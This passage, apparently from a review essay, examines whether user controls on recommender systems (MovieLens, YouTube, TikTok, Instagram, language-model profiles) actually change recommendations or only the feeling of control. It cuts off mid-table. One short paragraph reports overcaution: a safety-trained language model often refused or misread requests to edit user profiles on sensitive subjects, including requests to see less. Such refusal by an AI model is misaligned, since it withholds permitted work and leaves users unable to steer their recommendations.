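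Controls barely changed the star ratings, which averaged 3.27 for people without controls, 3.15 for those who adjusted bands and 3.38 for those who adjusted friends. The midpoint of the two control groups is almost exactly the figure for no control. The difference between the two control groups was statistically significant, so the kind of control may matter more than having one. Perhaps people know whose taste they trust better than they know how to weigh their own favourites. The ratings also count against the simplest version of the worry about biased judges, because the people who adjusted bands knew they had and still gave the lowest ratings.

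In *TasteWeights*, Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2012) found a larger gain with the full program, which also drew on Wikipedia and Twitter. Their 32 participants tuned it in three ways, then rated the recommendations from those three methods and six automatic ones, in random order. The researchers scored each list from these ratings, giving most weight to the top of the list and no credit for bands with two stars or fewer. The version in which participants watched the recommendations change as they moved the sliders averaged 7.54, against about 6.0 for the best automatic method.

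Participants rated everything in random order, which probably made it harder for them to favour a list just because they had adjusted it. But the researchers say this was "clearly not a fair comparison", because participants could see the results while adjusting them. Someone could keep dragging sliders until a favourite band reached the top, then give the band five stars. The list would fit her taste better but be little use for finding new music.

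The same participants were not very good at judging what had helped them. They considered Facebook the most useful source of recommendations, about 10% ahead of Wikipedia, although Wikipedia's recommendations had scored slightly higher. The researchers suspect that people favoured suggestions from friends they trusted.

### Tuning a film recommender

Harper, a research scientist at the University of Minnesota, complained that one music service seemed to pick only the most popular songs for him, and another only obscure ones. He could correct them only by skipping songs and hoping the selections improved. In 2015 he and five colleagues presented a more direct method in *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*. They added "more popular" and "less popular" buttons to MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films based on its members' ratings. Each press changed the list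 immediately, so members could see whether it had improved.

Members said their adjusted lists suited their preferences better than the original ones and were more helpful for finding something to watch. Because members had adjusted one of the lists themselves, these answers could reflect any of the possible benefits. The settings they chose are more informative. Most members asked for more popular films, some wanted to keep the list roughly as it was, and a minority asked for more obscure films.

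MovieLens could have satisfied much of that demand without giving users any controls, by favoring popular movies more in its default list, but this would have made the list worse for the minority who didn't want that change. Controls are most useful where people want different things, and a study that compares adjusted lists only with a poor default will overstate the benefit of control.

In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) recorded what MovieLens members did instead of asking what they thought. Members could choose among four algorithms named after characters in role-playing games. The site described the Peasant as "non-personalized" and said the Bard worked from a member's choice among groups of films. It described both the Warrior and the Wizard as "based on ratings", although they used different mathematics. The researchers randomly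 assigned each existing member to start with the Peasant, the Warrior or the Wizard, and showed a notice explaining that they could switch.

Over nearly five months, 748 of 3,005 members (24.9%) switched algorithms at least once. The choice affected what they saw. For an average member, the 24-film lists from the three starting algorithms contained about 54 different films out of a possible 72. The median switcher made three changes and finished within 18 hours, though one member made 7,296 changes.

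Of the members who switched, 72% ended up with a different algorithm from the one they started with. The Wizard was the most common final choice, with the Warrior fairly close behind and the Peasant much less popular. The Peasant's description may have put people off, but members could tell the Warrior from the Wizard only by the recommended films or the names. Among switchers who began with the Warrior, 21% moved once to the Wizard and stayed there, while 15% of those who began with the Wizard made the opposite move.

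Among members who switched recommenders, Ekstrand and colleagues found no sign that final choices varied with the recommender they started with. This is some of the better evidence that people choose for fit. Members who only wanted the satisfaction of changing something should have tended to end up with a different recommender from their first, so their final choices would have varied with where they started.

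The Wizard was also the most accurate at predicting members' recent ratings, but giving it to everyone would have disappointed the many people who preferred the Warrior. The researchers couldn't predict who these people were from the age of their accounts, the number of films they had rated or the variety of those films. If a developer can't predict which algorithm a person will prefer, it makes sense to let them try both. The predictions could also have failed because many of the preferences were slight, since the researchers didn't ask members how much they cared.

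Ekstrand and colleagues also found that 83% of switchers signed in again at least a week later, compared with 55% of other members. The researchers do not claim that switching caused the difference, and people who already liked the site may have been more curious about its settings. Every member had the switch, so there was no group without it for comparison. It is also unclear how satisfied people were with the algorithms they settled on. Half of those who switched only in their first session came back no more than twice afterwards.

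### Effort and expertise

Using a control takes attention away from listening to the music. In *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems*, Jin, Tintarev and Verbert (2018) measured cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, with a standard questionnaire that also covers demands such as time pressure and frustration. They paid 240 people to make a playlist of Spotify songs for an occasion, such as a dance party.

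The program had three kinds of control. People could choose which of their favourite artists, songs and genres it used, set how much each counted, or remove and reorder the songs it recommended. Turning each kind on or off gave eight versions, and 30 people used each one.

Cognitive load was lowest with no controls. Choosing the inputs and setting their weights each raised it, but people who could do both reported less load than people who could do only one. This makes sense because choosing an artist and deciding how much that artist should count are parts of the same task. With all three kinds of control, acceptance of the recommended songs was highest and cognitive load was not significantly higher. So using one control without a related one may be more tiring than using a larger set that works together.

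Their results on acceptance are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that people without controls accepted the fewest songs, but this is hard to reconcile with their statistical model, in which choosing inputs alone and setting weights alone each had a negative effect on acceptance. The version without controls was also an unusual baseline. The researchers left the unavailable controls visible but greyed out to keep the screen layout the same, and seeing sliders they couldn't use may have annoyed people who would have been content with a plain playlist.

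Everyone in that experiment also had to use the program for at least ten minutes. That is a reasonable way to make sure paid participants try it, but it means the experiment can't show how many people would quickly give up at home. In *ContextPlay*, a later experiment with 114 people, Jin, Htun and colleagues (2019) added controls for circumstances such as mood, weather and company. Participants rated the recommendations more highly than with controls for musical taste alone, and reported no more cognitive load. They were also more likely to change settings when they imagined a relaxing situation, such as resting on a sofa, so whether a person wants to use a control may depend on what they are doing.

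Explaining what each control does might reduce the effort. Tsai and Brusilovsky (2021), in *The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system*, tested controls and explanations together in a controlled study of 50 people. Their program let users adjust the blend of several sources of recommendations, and offered visual explanations of both the blend and each source. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes their work as showing that control and explanation interact in sometimes counterintuitive ways. A designer therefore can't assume that the benefit of an explanation will add to the benefit of a slider, as Knijnenburg and colleagues found with their graph and their weights.

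*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* also points out that most controls assume people know which adjustment to make. Someone may find her recommendations stale without knowing whether she wants newer films, stranger ones or a different genre. Harper's buttons mostly avoided this problem because anyone can recognise a popular film, and pressing the wrong button did no lasting harm. A slider for an algorithm's inner workings would be harder to use. Ekstrand and colleagues gave the example of a control labelled "Number of Latent Features", which would mean nothing to most viewers.

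Experts do not simply prefer more control. Knijnenburg and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about music felt less in control than others but thought more highly of the recommendations. The researchers suggest that whole bands were too crude a unit for these listeners, since a band can make both wonderful and terrible albums. Jin and colleagues also found that musically sophisticated people rated the recommendations as better, which made them accept more songs. But these people had more difficulty choosing, which made them accept fewer.

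### Editing a profile without changing the recommendations

Readable profiles give people another kind of control. *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial in which MovieLens members saw short summaries of what they had enjoyed recently, what they had liked over the years and what they had disliked. A language model wrote the summaries from their ratings. Members could rewrite them, and the model took the edits into account when it next updated the text. MovieLens did not use the edits to recommend films, so the trial happened to separate editing a profile from its effect on recommendations.

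Over eight weeks, 216 of 1,775 active members (12%) edited their summaries. The researchers had put a button on the home page and announced the feature with a pop-up message, so most of the others presumably had a chance to notice it. The members were keen film viewers, each with more than twenty ratings in the previous year. Both this figure and the 25% who switched algorithms would probably be lower on a typical app. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes controlling recommendations through written requests, cites earlier research showing that people rarely use existing recommenders' controls.

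Members who edited their summaries removed or completely rewrote more than half of the sentences about films they supposedly disliked, but kept nearly two-thirds of those about long-term favourites. Yet when the researchers checked 100 sets of summaries against the underlying data, 98% were faithful to it. The problem was often how the data was interpreted. One member said their ratings did not reflect their own taste because they watched films with other people and rated them afterwards.

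Members who made one edit viewed 226% more films than those who made none, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's activity before the trial. The edits themselves could not have improved the recommendations, so something else must explain most of this difference. People with a growing interest in films may have been more likely to edit. Reading the summary may also have prompted them to use the site more. Editors also changed more of their old ratings, which could have improved their recommendations a little because MovieLens bases them on ratings.

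The difference was small. Whether a person edited accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how many films members viewed, and for less than 1% in most other measures. The study also lacked a proper comparison group. Sun and colleagues describe the 1,559 members who made no edits as having read and reflected on their summaries, but opening the page was voluntary and some may never have opened it. Members who edited once gave films higher ratings on average than those who edited repeatedly. The researchers suspect that repeated editing reflected frustration with a system that kept getting things wrong, but they had no clear evidence for this.

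Only 26 editors completed the final survey. They said the summaries did little to help them understand their preferences or the recommendations, and their overall satisfaction was moderate. One called the model "a global averaging calculator". But when the researchers compared how four members had described their own tastes before and after the trial, the later descriptions were mostly more specific. Any benefit may have been that people understood themselves better, but four people are too few to be confident of that.

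People have responded better to other profiles. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which thousands of people on a video platform saw a language model's label for a group of videos they had recently watched. Over 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. Some people therefore found the label accurate but didn't much want more videos on that topic, which is a reason to let people edit even accurate labels.

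A profile that describes a user accurately may not improve her recommendations, though. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) asked 64 people whether they recognised themselves in profiles of their musical taste, and their answers were only weakly related to how well the profiles worked for recommending music. Someone could therefore rewrite her profile until it sounded exactly like her and get no better songs. Mamie and van den Bergh found that edits to their film profiles shifted the predicted ratings of every genre alike, so her edits might not even change the order of the list.

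People can also feel much more in control without having adjusted any recommendations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a clickable mock-up of a video app modelled on TikTok. Its sliders appeared to set how much the feed relied on a person's age, searches or friends, and how many random videos to mix in, but they didn't change any real recommendations. Participants rated their control over the recommenders they normally used at 2.77 out of 5 and their control over the mock-up at 4.51. Their rating of how clear the system's explanations were rose almost as much, from 2.95 to 4.63.

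These differences are very large, but participants were comparing real apps that they had used for years, and that had sometimes disappointed them, to a better one whose behavior they had spent about an hour imagining. The researchers acknowledge that people might react differently in real use. One participant said that an app that promises control must then perform well, "otherwise frustration will deepen".

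Some participants trusted the mock-up more because the controls existed, even if they would not use them or were unsure what they did. One said that having so many settings made her think less about whether a company might sell her data and more about adjusting her feed. Satisfaction ratings would miss this drawback of control, or even count it as a benefit. Five others were uncomfortable with a diary that showed how their actions had changed their feed, because they felt watched, and two felt "objectified" by the detailed categories of data.

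### Telling the benefits apart

The studies with the best comparison groups were short, while those that followed people for weeks or months had no group without the control.

| Study | People | Compared with | Behaviour recorded | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knijnenburg and colleagues | 267 | People without controls or a graph | Time spent looking at recommendations | One session |
| Bostandjiev and colleagues | 32 | Six automatic methods | None beyond ratings | One session |
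| Ekstrand and colleagues | 3,005 | Members with other starting algorithms | Switches and return visits | Nearly five months |
| Jin and colleagues | 240 | People with greyed-out controls | Clicks and songs liked | One session |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,775 | Members who made no edits | Visits, viewings and ratings | Eight weeks |
| Wu and colleagues | 19 | The same people's view of existing apps | None beyond comments and votes | One session |

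None of these studies gave one group a working control and another a convincing sham. Users could see that the greyed-out sliders did not work, and everyone in the study by Wu and colleagues used the same mock-up. Without a sham group, researchers can't tell how much of a good rating comes from the new recommendations and how much from users having chosen them.

Suppose a music service gives one group of listeners a working slider for popularity. A second group gets a sham, an identical slider, but each person receives songs selected by another listener's setting. A third group has no slider. The three groups rate their songs 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 out of 5 on average. The 0.3-point difference between the working slider and the sham comes from songs that match the listener's own setting. The 0.3-point difference between the sham and no slider comes from listeners believing that they have chosen.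 Without the sham group, researchers would have credited the whole 0.6 points to better recommendations.

To measure understanding as well, the researchers could show a fourth group how the service picks its songs without letting them change anything, much as Knijnenburg and colleagues did with their graph. They would also need to ask everyone again a month later, because listeners who were only pleased to be consulted may have lost interest by then, while those whose songs suit them better should still be playing them.

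## Whether a user's edit changes what the system serves

The music service in that example needed a sham slider to separate the effect of better songs from the pleasure of choosing them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, actually built a sham control to test a more basic question, whether YouTube's controls change its recommendations at all.

### YouTube's buttons

People who get videos they don't want on YouTube can dislike them, mark them "Not interested", remove them from their watch history or choose "Don't recommend channel". Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested all four options for Mozilla with 22,722 volunteers. Each volunteer installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. Five groups got a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. In four of these groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, and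 in the fifth it sent nothing. The sixth group had no button.

The volunteers took part between December 2021 and June 2022, so the results apply to YouTube as it was more than four years ago. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 of them rejected at least one video, averaging about five each.

The researchers measured unwanted recommendations by pairing each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and the team trained a model on those judgements to estimate the rest of the 163 million pairs.

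Among the pairs the assistants judged, Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Each figure is relative to people whose button did nothing.

These percentages come from an unusual sample, because the team mostly gave the assistants pairs with a wide range of predicted risk. The assistants judged 22% of their pairs to be bad, but Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a rate of only about 2.3% across all pairs from people with the sham button. Someone who rejected one video and sent no signal could therefore expect about 23 similar videos in the next 1,000 recommendations. If the 43% reduction held for all pairs, the most effective button would have cut that to about 13.

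The volunteers did not rate the later recommendations, so it is also unclear how many of those videos they would have minded. One of Mozilla's examples of a bad pair is a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films followed by a list of the scariest opening scenes. Someone who rejected the first list because it gave away an ending might have enjoyed the second. Mozilla accepts that one press may not be a good reason to remove a whole topic, and that people may have kept watching similar videos.

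In a statement that the technology news site 9to5Google reprinted, a YouTube spokesperson replied that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work.

The reply is a fair defence of "Don't recommend channel", whose label mentions only a channel. In the sham group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% for people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". So the button removed roughly three-quarters of the channel's recommendations, although a viewer could reasonably expect it to remove all of them. Some people may have found the channel through search and watched it again, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

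The defence works less well for "Not interested", because a viewer can't tell from the label whether it applies to the video, the channel or the subject.

### Later audits

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result for the same button in August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data. Viewers simulated by software each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then used one method of getting rid of the topic 40 times. "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the videos on the topic from the homepage.

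| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, according to Mozilla | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, according to Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the software disliked |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

YouTube could have changed the button in those two months, but the studies also tested it very differently. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos on any subject and went on using YouTube as usual, while the simulated viewers repeatedly rejected one subject and watched nothing else in the meantime. So "Not interested" may be a weak signal that adds up with repetition. The 88% figure also comes from only about 20 simulated viewers and the first ten recommendations on each homepage.

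The two studies agree about the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. Liu and colleagues found no significant reduction there with any method, and Mozilla found weaker effects there than on the homepage. According to Mozilla, YouTube may give less weight to earlier feedback there because it already has data on what the person is watching.

Many YouTube users don't know these controls exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube and found that 44% did not know about "Not interested" and only 35% had heard of "Don't recommend channel". People seem to give more feedback when the controls are easier to reach. After excluding the heaviest users of feedback, Mozilla found that volunteers with its one-click button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those without it.

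A more recent audit looked at TikTok, which chooses videos largely from what people watch and skip. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied an account by recording the messages the app sent to TikTok as the account watched videos, then replaying them from new accounts. The copies had identical histories, so if the researchers treated them differently, any large difference in their feeds probably came from the treatment.

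The researchers made copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. The button was also more effective than skipping in most, but not all, of the later runs. It is hard to find, because users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu.

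The effect did not always last. After 200 videos, Kaplan and colleagues had some of the accounts start watching their old topic again. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs where the account had only skipped videos, and less often where the account had pressed "Not interested". Bringing the topic back is right if a user has changed her mind about cooking, but wrong if she is trying to give up sports betting and watches a few videos in a weak moment. Her viewing alone doesn't show which case applies. An explicit instruction could, but only if the system stores it and gives it priority over her later viewing.

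### From an edit to a video on Instagram

Meta has built a system that does this. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable list of interests that the company uses on Instagram and Facebook. In the paper's example, a user removes "Reality TV" from her list and adds "Painting". Parts of the system have been running for more than a year.

1. A language model reads a condensed record of her recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words.
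2. The software looks for events in her history that support each proposal, and drops proposals with fewer than three.
3. Instagram shows her a selection of the remaining interests on a page called "Your Algorithm".
4. She makes her two changes. The system stores them separately from its own inferences and gives them priority until she changes them again.
5. The software looks for painting videos. It searches by keyword and by similarity of content, and a further model can generate suggestions. If she has watched anything relevant before, it also looks for videos that appealed to people who watched the same things.
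6. The ranking software gives the painting videos a temporary boost and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. It filters out videos that match "Reality TV".
7. A counter keeps track of how many painting videos she has seen lately. If she has had a lot, the system holds back, and if she has had few, it looks for more.

The search in step 5 collects a small pool of candidates from all the videos on Instagram, and the recommender ranks only that pool. If the pool contains no painting videos, reranking can't add one.

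In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests accurate. Each person saw about 18 interests on average, so roughly two of them were wrong. The most common reason for rejecting an interest (41% of rejections) was that the user had watched such videos without being personally interested. Another 29% of rejections were for interests the user no longer had. As with the MovieLens summaries, the system's errors were often wrong inferences from what people had in fact watched.

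Accuracy of this kind doesn't measure what happens after an edit. To find out, Guo and colleagues checked how often a new interest led to a matching video on the same day. Among people who then watched more than ten videos, users got at least one match for an average of 79.6% of their new interests. A separate model that analyzed the videos themselves classified 87.2% of the matches as on topic.

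### How many edits would have seemed to work anyway

Some of those people would have seen a matching video even if Instagram had ignored their edit. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit gives an idea of how easily this can happen. An account that had shown no interest in anything got a feed in which 8.5% of videos were about cooking and 1.5% about sports betting. If each video is an independent draw, the chance of at least one cooking video among the next 20 is

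1 − (1 − 0.085)²⁰ ≈ 0.83

For sports betting it is about 0.26. So a person who told such a feed that she liked cooking would have an 83% chance of getting a match within 20 videos even if the control did nothing.

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment that allows a similar comparison for Instagram. They randomly assigned users to the normal system or to versions with more and more parts switched off. The share of new interests that got a match on the same day fell at three of these steps.

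| Part switched off | Further loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Temporary ranking boost | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 percentage points |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 percentage points |
| All of them together | 33.5 percentage points |

The researchers also switched off the filter for unwanted interests, which made no measurable difference to the delivery of wanted ones. The order in which they removed the parts affects the split between them, but not the total.

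Guo and colleagues say that a "substantial share" of new interests still got a match with everything switched off, without giving the figure. Subtracting the loss from the normal rate gives an estimate:

79.6% − 33.5 percentage points ≈ 46%

Out of 100 newly added interests, then, about 80 got a matching video that day. About 46 of those 80, more than half, would have got one without the mechanism, so the mechanism was responsible for about 34.

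The true figure could be some way above or below 46%, because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match than the 79.6% figure did, and Guo and colleagues warn that the rates in the stripped-down versions are not those of the real product. The 33.5-point difference is more reliable because it comes from random assignment, and it is good evidence that adding an interest gives people actual control. But a user who adds "Painting" and sees a watercolour that evening has learned very little about whether the control works.

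There is less evidence on removing interests. In another randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the existing filter and also lowered the ranking of videos similar to an unwanted interest. This reduced the reappearance of unwanted interests by 11.8% on the same day and 24% after 28 days. These figures compare the new version of the control with the existing one, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often unwanted interests came back under either. Mozilla's question of how much unwanted material a control prevents compared with doing nothing remains unanswered for Instagram.

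People's reactions to the videos they had asked for were mixed. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on each one.

One possible explanation is that someone adds "Painting" because she would like to be a person who paints, then taps "like" on a lesson in perspective but leaves it for something funnier. Another is that the matching videos are less well chosen than the ones the recommender picks from years of behaviour. Nobody randomly assigned these videos, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Guo and colleagues also compared them with videos that people found through Instagram's search. The videos from added interests were liked at 1.9 times the rate and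 got 26% more viewing time per showing. But people often search for something specific, so they may leave a video as soon as they see it's the wrong one.

The paper does not measure wellbeing or whether people were happier with their time on Instagram, so the 10% fall in viewing time could be good or bad. A person who wanted to watch less reality television, for example, might be pleased to find her feed a little easier to stop watching.

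### Editing a written profile in simulation

Few researchers outside companies such as Meta can experiment on a working feed, so many simulate users' edits, as Zhou and colleagues do in SteerEval. Their tests cover 94 descriptions, 19 of them genres and 75 of them content warnings such as "the dog dies".

Their measure is the probability that a random film that fits the description ranks above a random film that doesn't. Asking for more of something raised this probability by 0.048 on average, and asking for less lowered it by 0.027. Each test used 50 films of each kind, so the average matching film rose by about 2.4 places out of 100 (50 × 0.048) or fell by about 1.3 (50 × 0.027). The edits usually had the intended effect, but many users would probably not notice it.

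One version of the recommender ranked films by how close their descriptions were in meaning to the user's profile. When the researchers added a sentence to the profile saying that the user did not want films of a certain kind, those films rose by about 2.4 places instead of falling. A person trying to avoid films about suicide could therefore be shown more of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning a subject brings the profile closer to films about it, even if the sentence says that the user dislikes them.

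The version that asked a language model to score each film did better, but the model often didn't know what happens in a film. Genres were much easier to steer than content warnings. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies moved the matching films by less than a tenth of a place. When the researchers told the model which films fitted each description, the average effect of asking for less grew from 1.3 places to 8.4. Much of the weakness therefore came from missing information about the films, some of which a company could supply.

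Safety training caused a different problem. Zhou and colleagues dropped 53 content warnings from their main results because the language model too often refused to edit the profile or misread the request. They noticed this especially with requests to see more of certain sensitive subjects. But for some warnings, requests to see less also failed, and these are the subjects people may most want to avoid.

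A recommender can also predict ratings well without responding usefully to edits. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues published a design that writes a profile of each user from past reviews, then uses it to predict how many stars the user would give a film. They argued that people could correct their recommendations by editing the text. Mamie and van den Bergh reproduced its accuracy almost exactly, with a typical error on Amazon film reviews of 0.952 stars compared with the original 0.944. But when they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime, the share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%.

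They found out why by separating each predicted rating into three parts:

predicted rating = user's general level + film's general level + match between them

An edit that changes only the user's general level adds the same amount to every film's predicted rating. If a romance has a predicted rating of 4.10 and a thriller 4.00, adding 0.07 to both gives 4.17 and 4.07, and the romance still ranks higher. The edit to crime had roughly this effect, raising predicted ratings by 0.07 on average.

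Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to the training data, which contained only films that people had chosen to watch and review, so the model had little chance to learn what a bad match between a person and a film looks like. In their words, editing lets people control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended". They suggest training the same kind of recommender to rank films, with examples of films that the user did not choose.

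*CTRL-Rec* avoids this problem by scoring requests separately. A user writes a request such as "movies with inclement weather", and the software estimates how well each film fits. It then combines a ranking based on the request with one based on the user's past behaviour. To make this fast enough for a large catalogue, the researchers had a language model judge many pairs of requests and films, then trained smaller models to imitate its judgements.

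How much a request changes depends on the weight that it gets. Suppose a comedy is 1st on the user's past behaviour and 40th on her request, while a storm film is 30th on her behaviour and 1st on her request. If the request has weight *w*, the combined positions are

comedy: (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 40

storm film: (1 − *w*) × 30 + *w* × 1

The system recommends the film with the lower score. With *w* = 0.2, the comedy scores 8.8 and the storm film 24.2, so the user gets the comedy despite her request. She would get the storm film only if *w* were above about 0.43. In their study with real users, the researchers set *w* to 0.995, so the request almost entirely determined the recommendations. A company that earns money from viewing time might choose a much lower weight, and users would see the same text box. The researchers suggest that users could set the weight themselves.

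In a simulation, a language model saw one user's recommendations and tried to turn them into another user's by writing requests. Filters for genre and decade already closed much of the gap between the two sets, and requests closed 30 to 45% of what was left. In a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, 5% of the recommended films were ones they had already seen when they could use both requests and filters, compared with 15% with filters alone. Adding requests did not make them significantly more likely to mark films as interesting.

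The simulated user had an easier task than the real ones because it could see the list it was aiming for. Real people may not know what they want until they see it. One participant started with a detailed request, then decided she would rather keep it vague and be surprised. Simulated edits also tend to be simple. *SteerEval* adds a clear sentence about one subject, and in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* a language model adds or removes one concept at a time. A real user might write conflicting requests or forget one she made months earlier.

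Simulations of this kind also can't show what people do next. Real users sometimes ask for fewer crime films and then click on one the following evening, which the simulated users don't do. The TikTok audit suggests that such behaviour can undo the earlier request. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out changes in behaviour over time, how long an edit lasts and the effort of making it. An edit that works in simulation therefore shows only that the control could work. Simulation is still useful for identifying edits that fail, because an edit that doesn't change the ranking under ideal conditions is unlikely to work better in ordinary use.

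### An editable layer in place of the internals

Meta's system gives people a fair amount of actual control without showing them the model's internals. Guo and colleagues say their central design choice was "not to expose the recommender's entire internal state". Users can edit a separate layer of named interests, built for people to read, and the rest of the software turns their edits into searches, ranking boosts and filters.

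By contrast, Mamie and van den Bergh had deeper access than any Instagram user when they steered their recommender's activations, yet the recommendations hardly changed. Deeper access to a model does not by itself give a person more control over its output. The Instagram edits worked because engineers had connected the list to the feed, and the experiment showed how much each part of that connection contributed.

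An editable layer also has drawbacks. Removing "Reality TV" from the list does not erase what the recommender has learned from a user's years of watching it. This may be why filtering alone let unwanted interests reappear, and why ranking similar videos lower helped. Users also see only a selection of their interests, and Meta checks both inferred and typed interests against its rules on sensitive subjects. A user who types an interest that fails the check gets an error message, but she may never find out about a pattern the recommender has learned that Meta prefers not to name, and she can't correct it.

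The airline could build something similar for its chat assistant. The app could show a passenger a line reading "prefers the cheapest option" instead of a slider attached to the model's estimate of her income. It could then let her delete the line and make sure that the assistant no longer used it. That last step would be the hardest to check. Meta can count painting videos, but a single answer can't show whether an assistant has stopped assuming that a passenger is short of money. The airline would have to ask the assistant the same questions many times, with and without the line, and compare the flights it suggested. It would also have to look for other clues to the passenger's income, because the model could infer it again from the way she writes.

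## Feeling in control without being in control

The airline could run that comparison, but a passenger would probably judge her edit by the next answer or two. She might feel in control whether or not it had done anything. Psychologists began studying that feeling in the 1970s with lottery tickets.

### From lottery tickets to sliders

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. She thought it arises when a game of chance has features of games of skill, such as a competitor, a choice, familiar materials or active involvement. All six of her experiments supported this prediction, including one in which people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent.

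*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known experiment. Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. She let 27 people choose a card and gave 26 others a card matched to one that a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name their price. The choosers wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

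In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. So feeling involved with one option may lead people to turn down a better one.

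Clark and Wohl also discuss controls that do nothing. Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels, although the machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin. A sham control can help people. In one experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt less panic, even though the dial had no effect.

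Later researchers have struggled to reproduce Langer's finding about choice. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the office workers may have asked for more money because they liked the player on their card, or because they would have regretted selling a winning ticket. Neither reason requires believing that their ticket was more likely to win. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing among identical options rarely made people expect a better result.

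In one of these experiments, people ate one of four chocolates that looked the same. The researchers told them the flavours might differ, but all four were plain dark chocolate. People who chose their own chocolate rated it 7.11 out of 9 on average and people who got one at random rated theirs 7.00, but the difference was not significant.

Choosing did have an effect when people estimated the chance that their box contained a dollar. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, while people with an assigned box gave theirs 32.1%. But about three-quarters of participants correctly put the chance at one in three. The researchers concluded that the others had favoured a particular box from the start, and that choosing let them take it.

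Clark and Wohl reply that this is also how people gamble. Someone who plays a relative's birthday already believes the number is special, and choice is one of several things that can strengthen that belief.

A software slider labeled "Popularity" or "Warmth" leads people to expect different results from different positions, whereas nothing about three identical boxes suggests that one is luckier. The experiments by Klusowski and colleagues therefore don't rule out a placebo effect from sliders. They suggest that any such effect would come more from what people believe about a slider than from the act of choosing a position.

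### A slider that shuffled the feed

*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect on social media. In two studies, one with interviews and one online, people used an experimental Twitter feed with a slider for the popularity of posts. One version of the slider worked, and another showed posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The placebo version raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025).

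When the feed didn't match what they expected, users often blamed themselves, whether the slider worked or was random. Hsu and colleagues add that people easily found reasons why an unexpected post fitted the setting. For example, someone who has asked for popular posts and gets one with three likes might decide that it is popular among her friends.

This is a problem for the argument that users can learn what a control does by experimenting with it. A passenger who thinks she has set the airline's slider badly will probably move it again rather than report that it is broken.

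Vaccaro and colleagues also studied how people controlled their feeds in everyday life. Using the platforms' own settings had little effect on satisfaction, and people often relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly. Many real settings have vague or delayed effects. Perhaps the experimental slider pleased people more because it was in front of them and changed the feed immediately.

### The retest

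Hsu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2018 study, suspected that the original slider might have pleased people for reasons other than a placebo effect. In 2023 they ran a new experiment with a survey panel recruited from a random sample of US addresses. After removing unreliable responses and some other cases, they had 762 people in five randomly assigned groups.

| Setting | Order of posts at the start | People | People who used it |
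|---|---|---|---|
| None | By date | 66 | – |
| None | Random | 66 | – |
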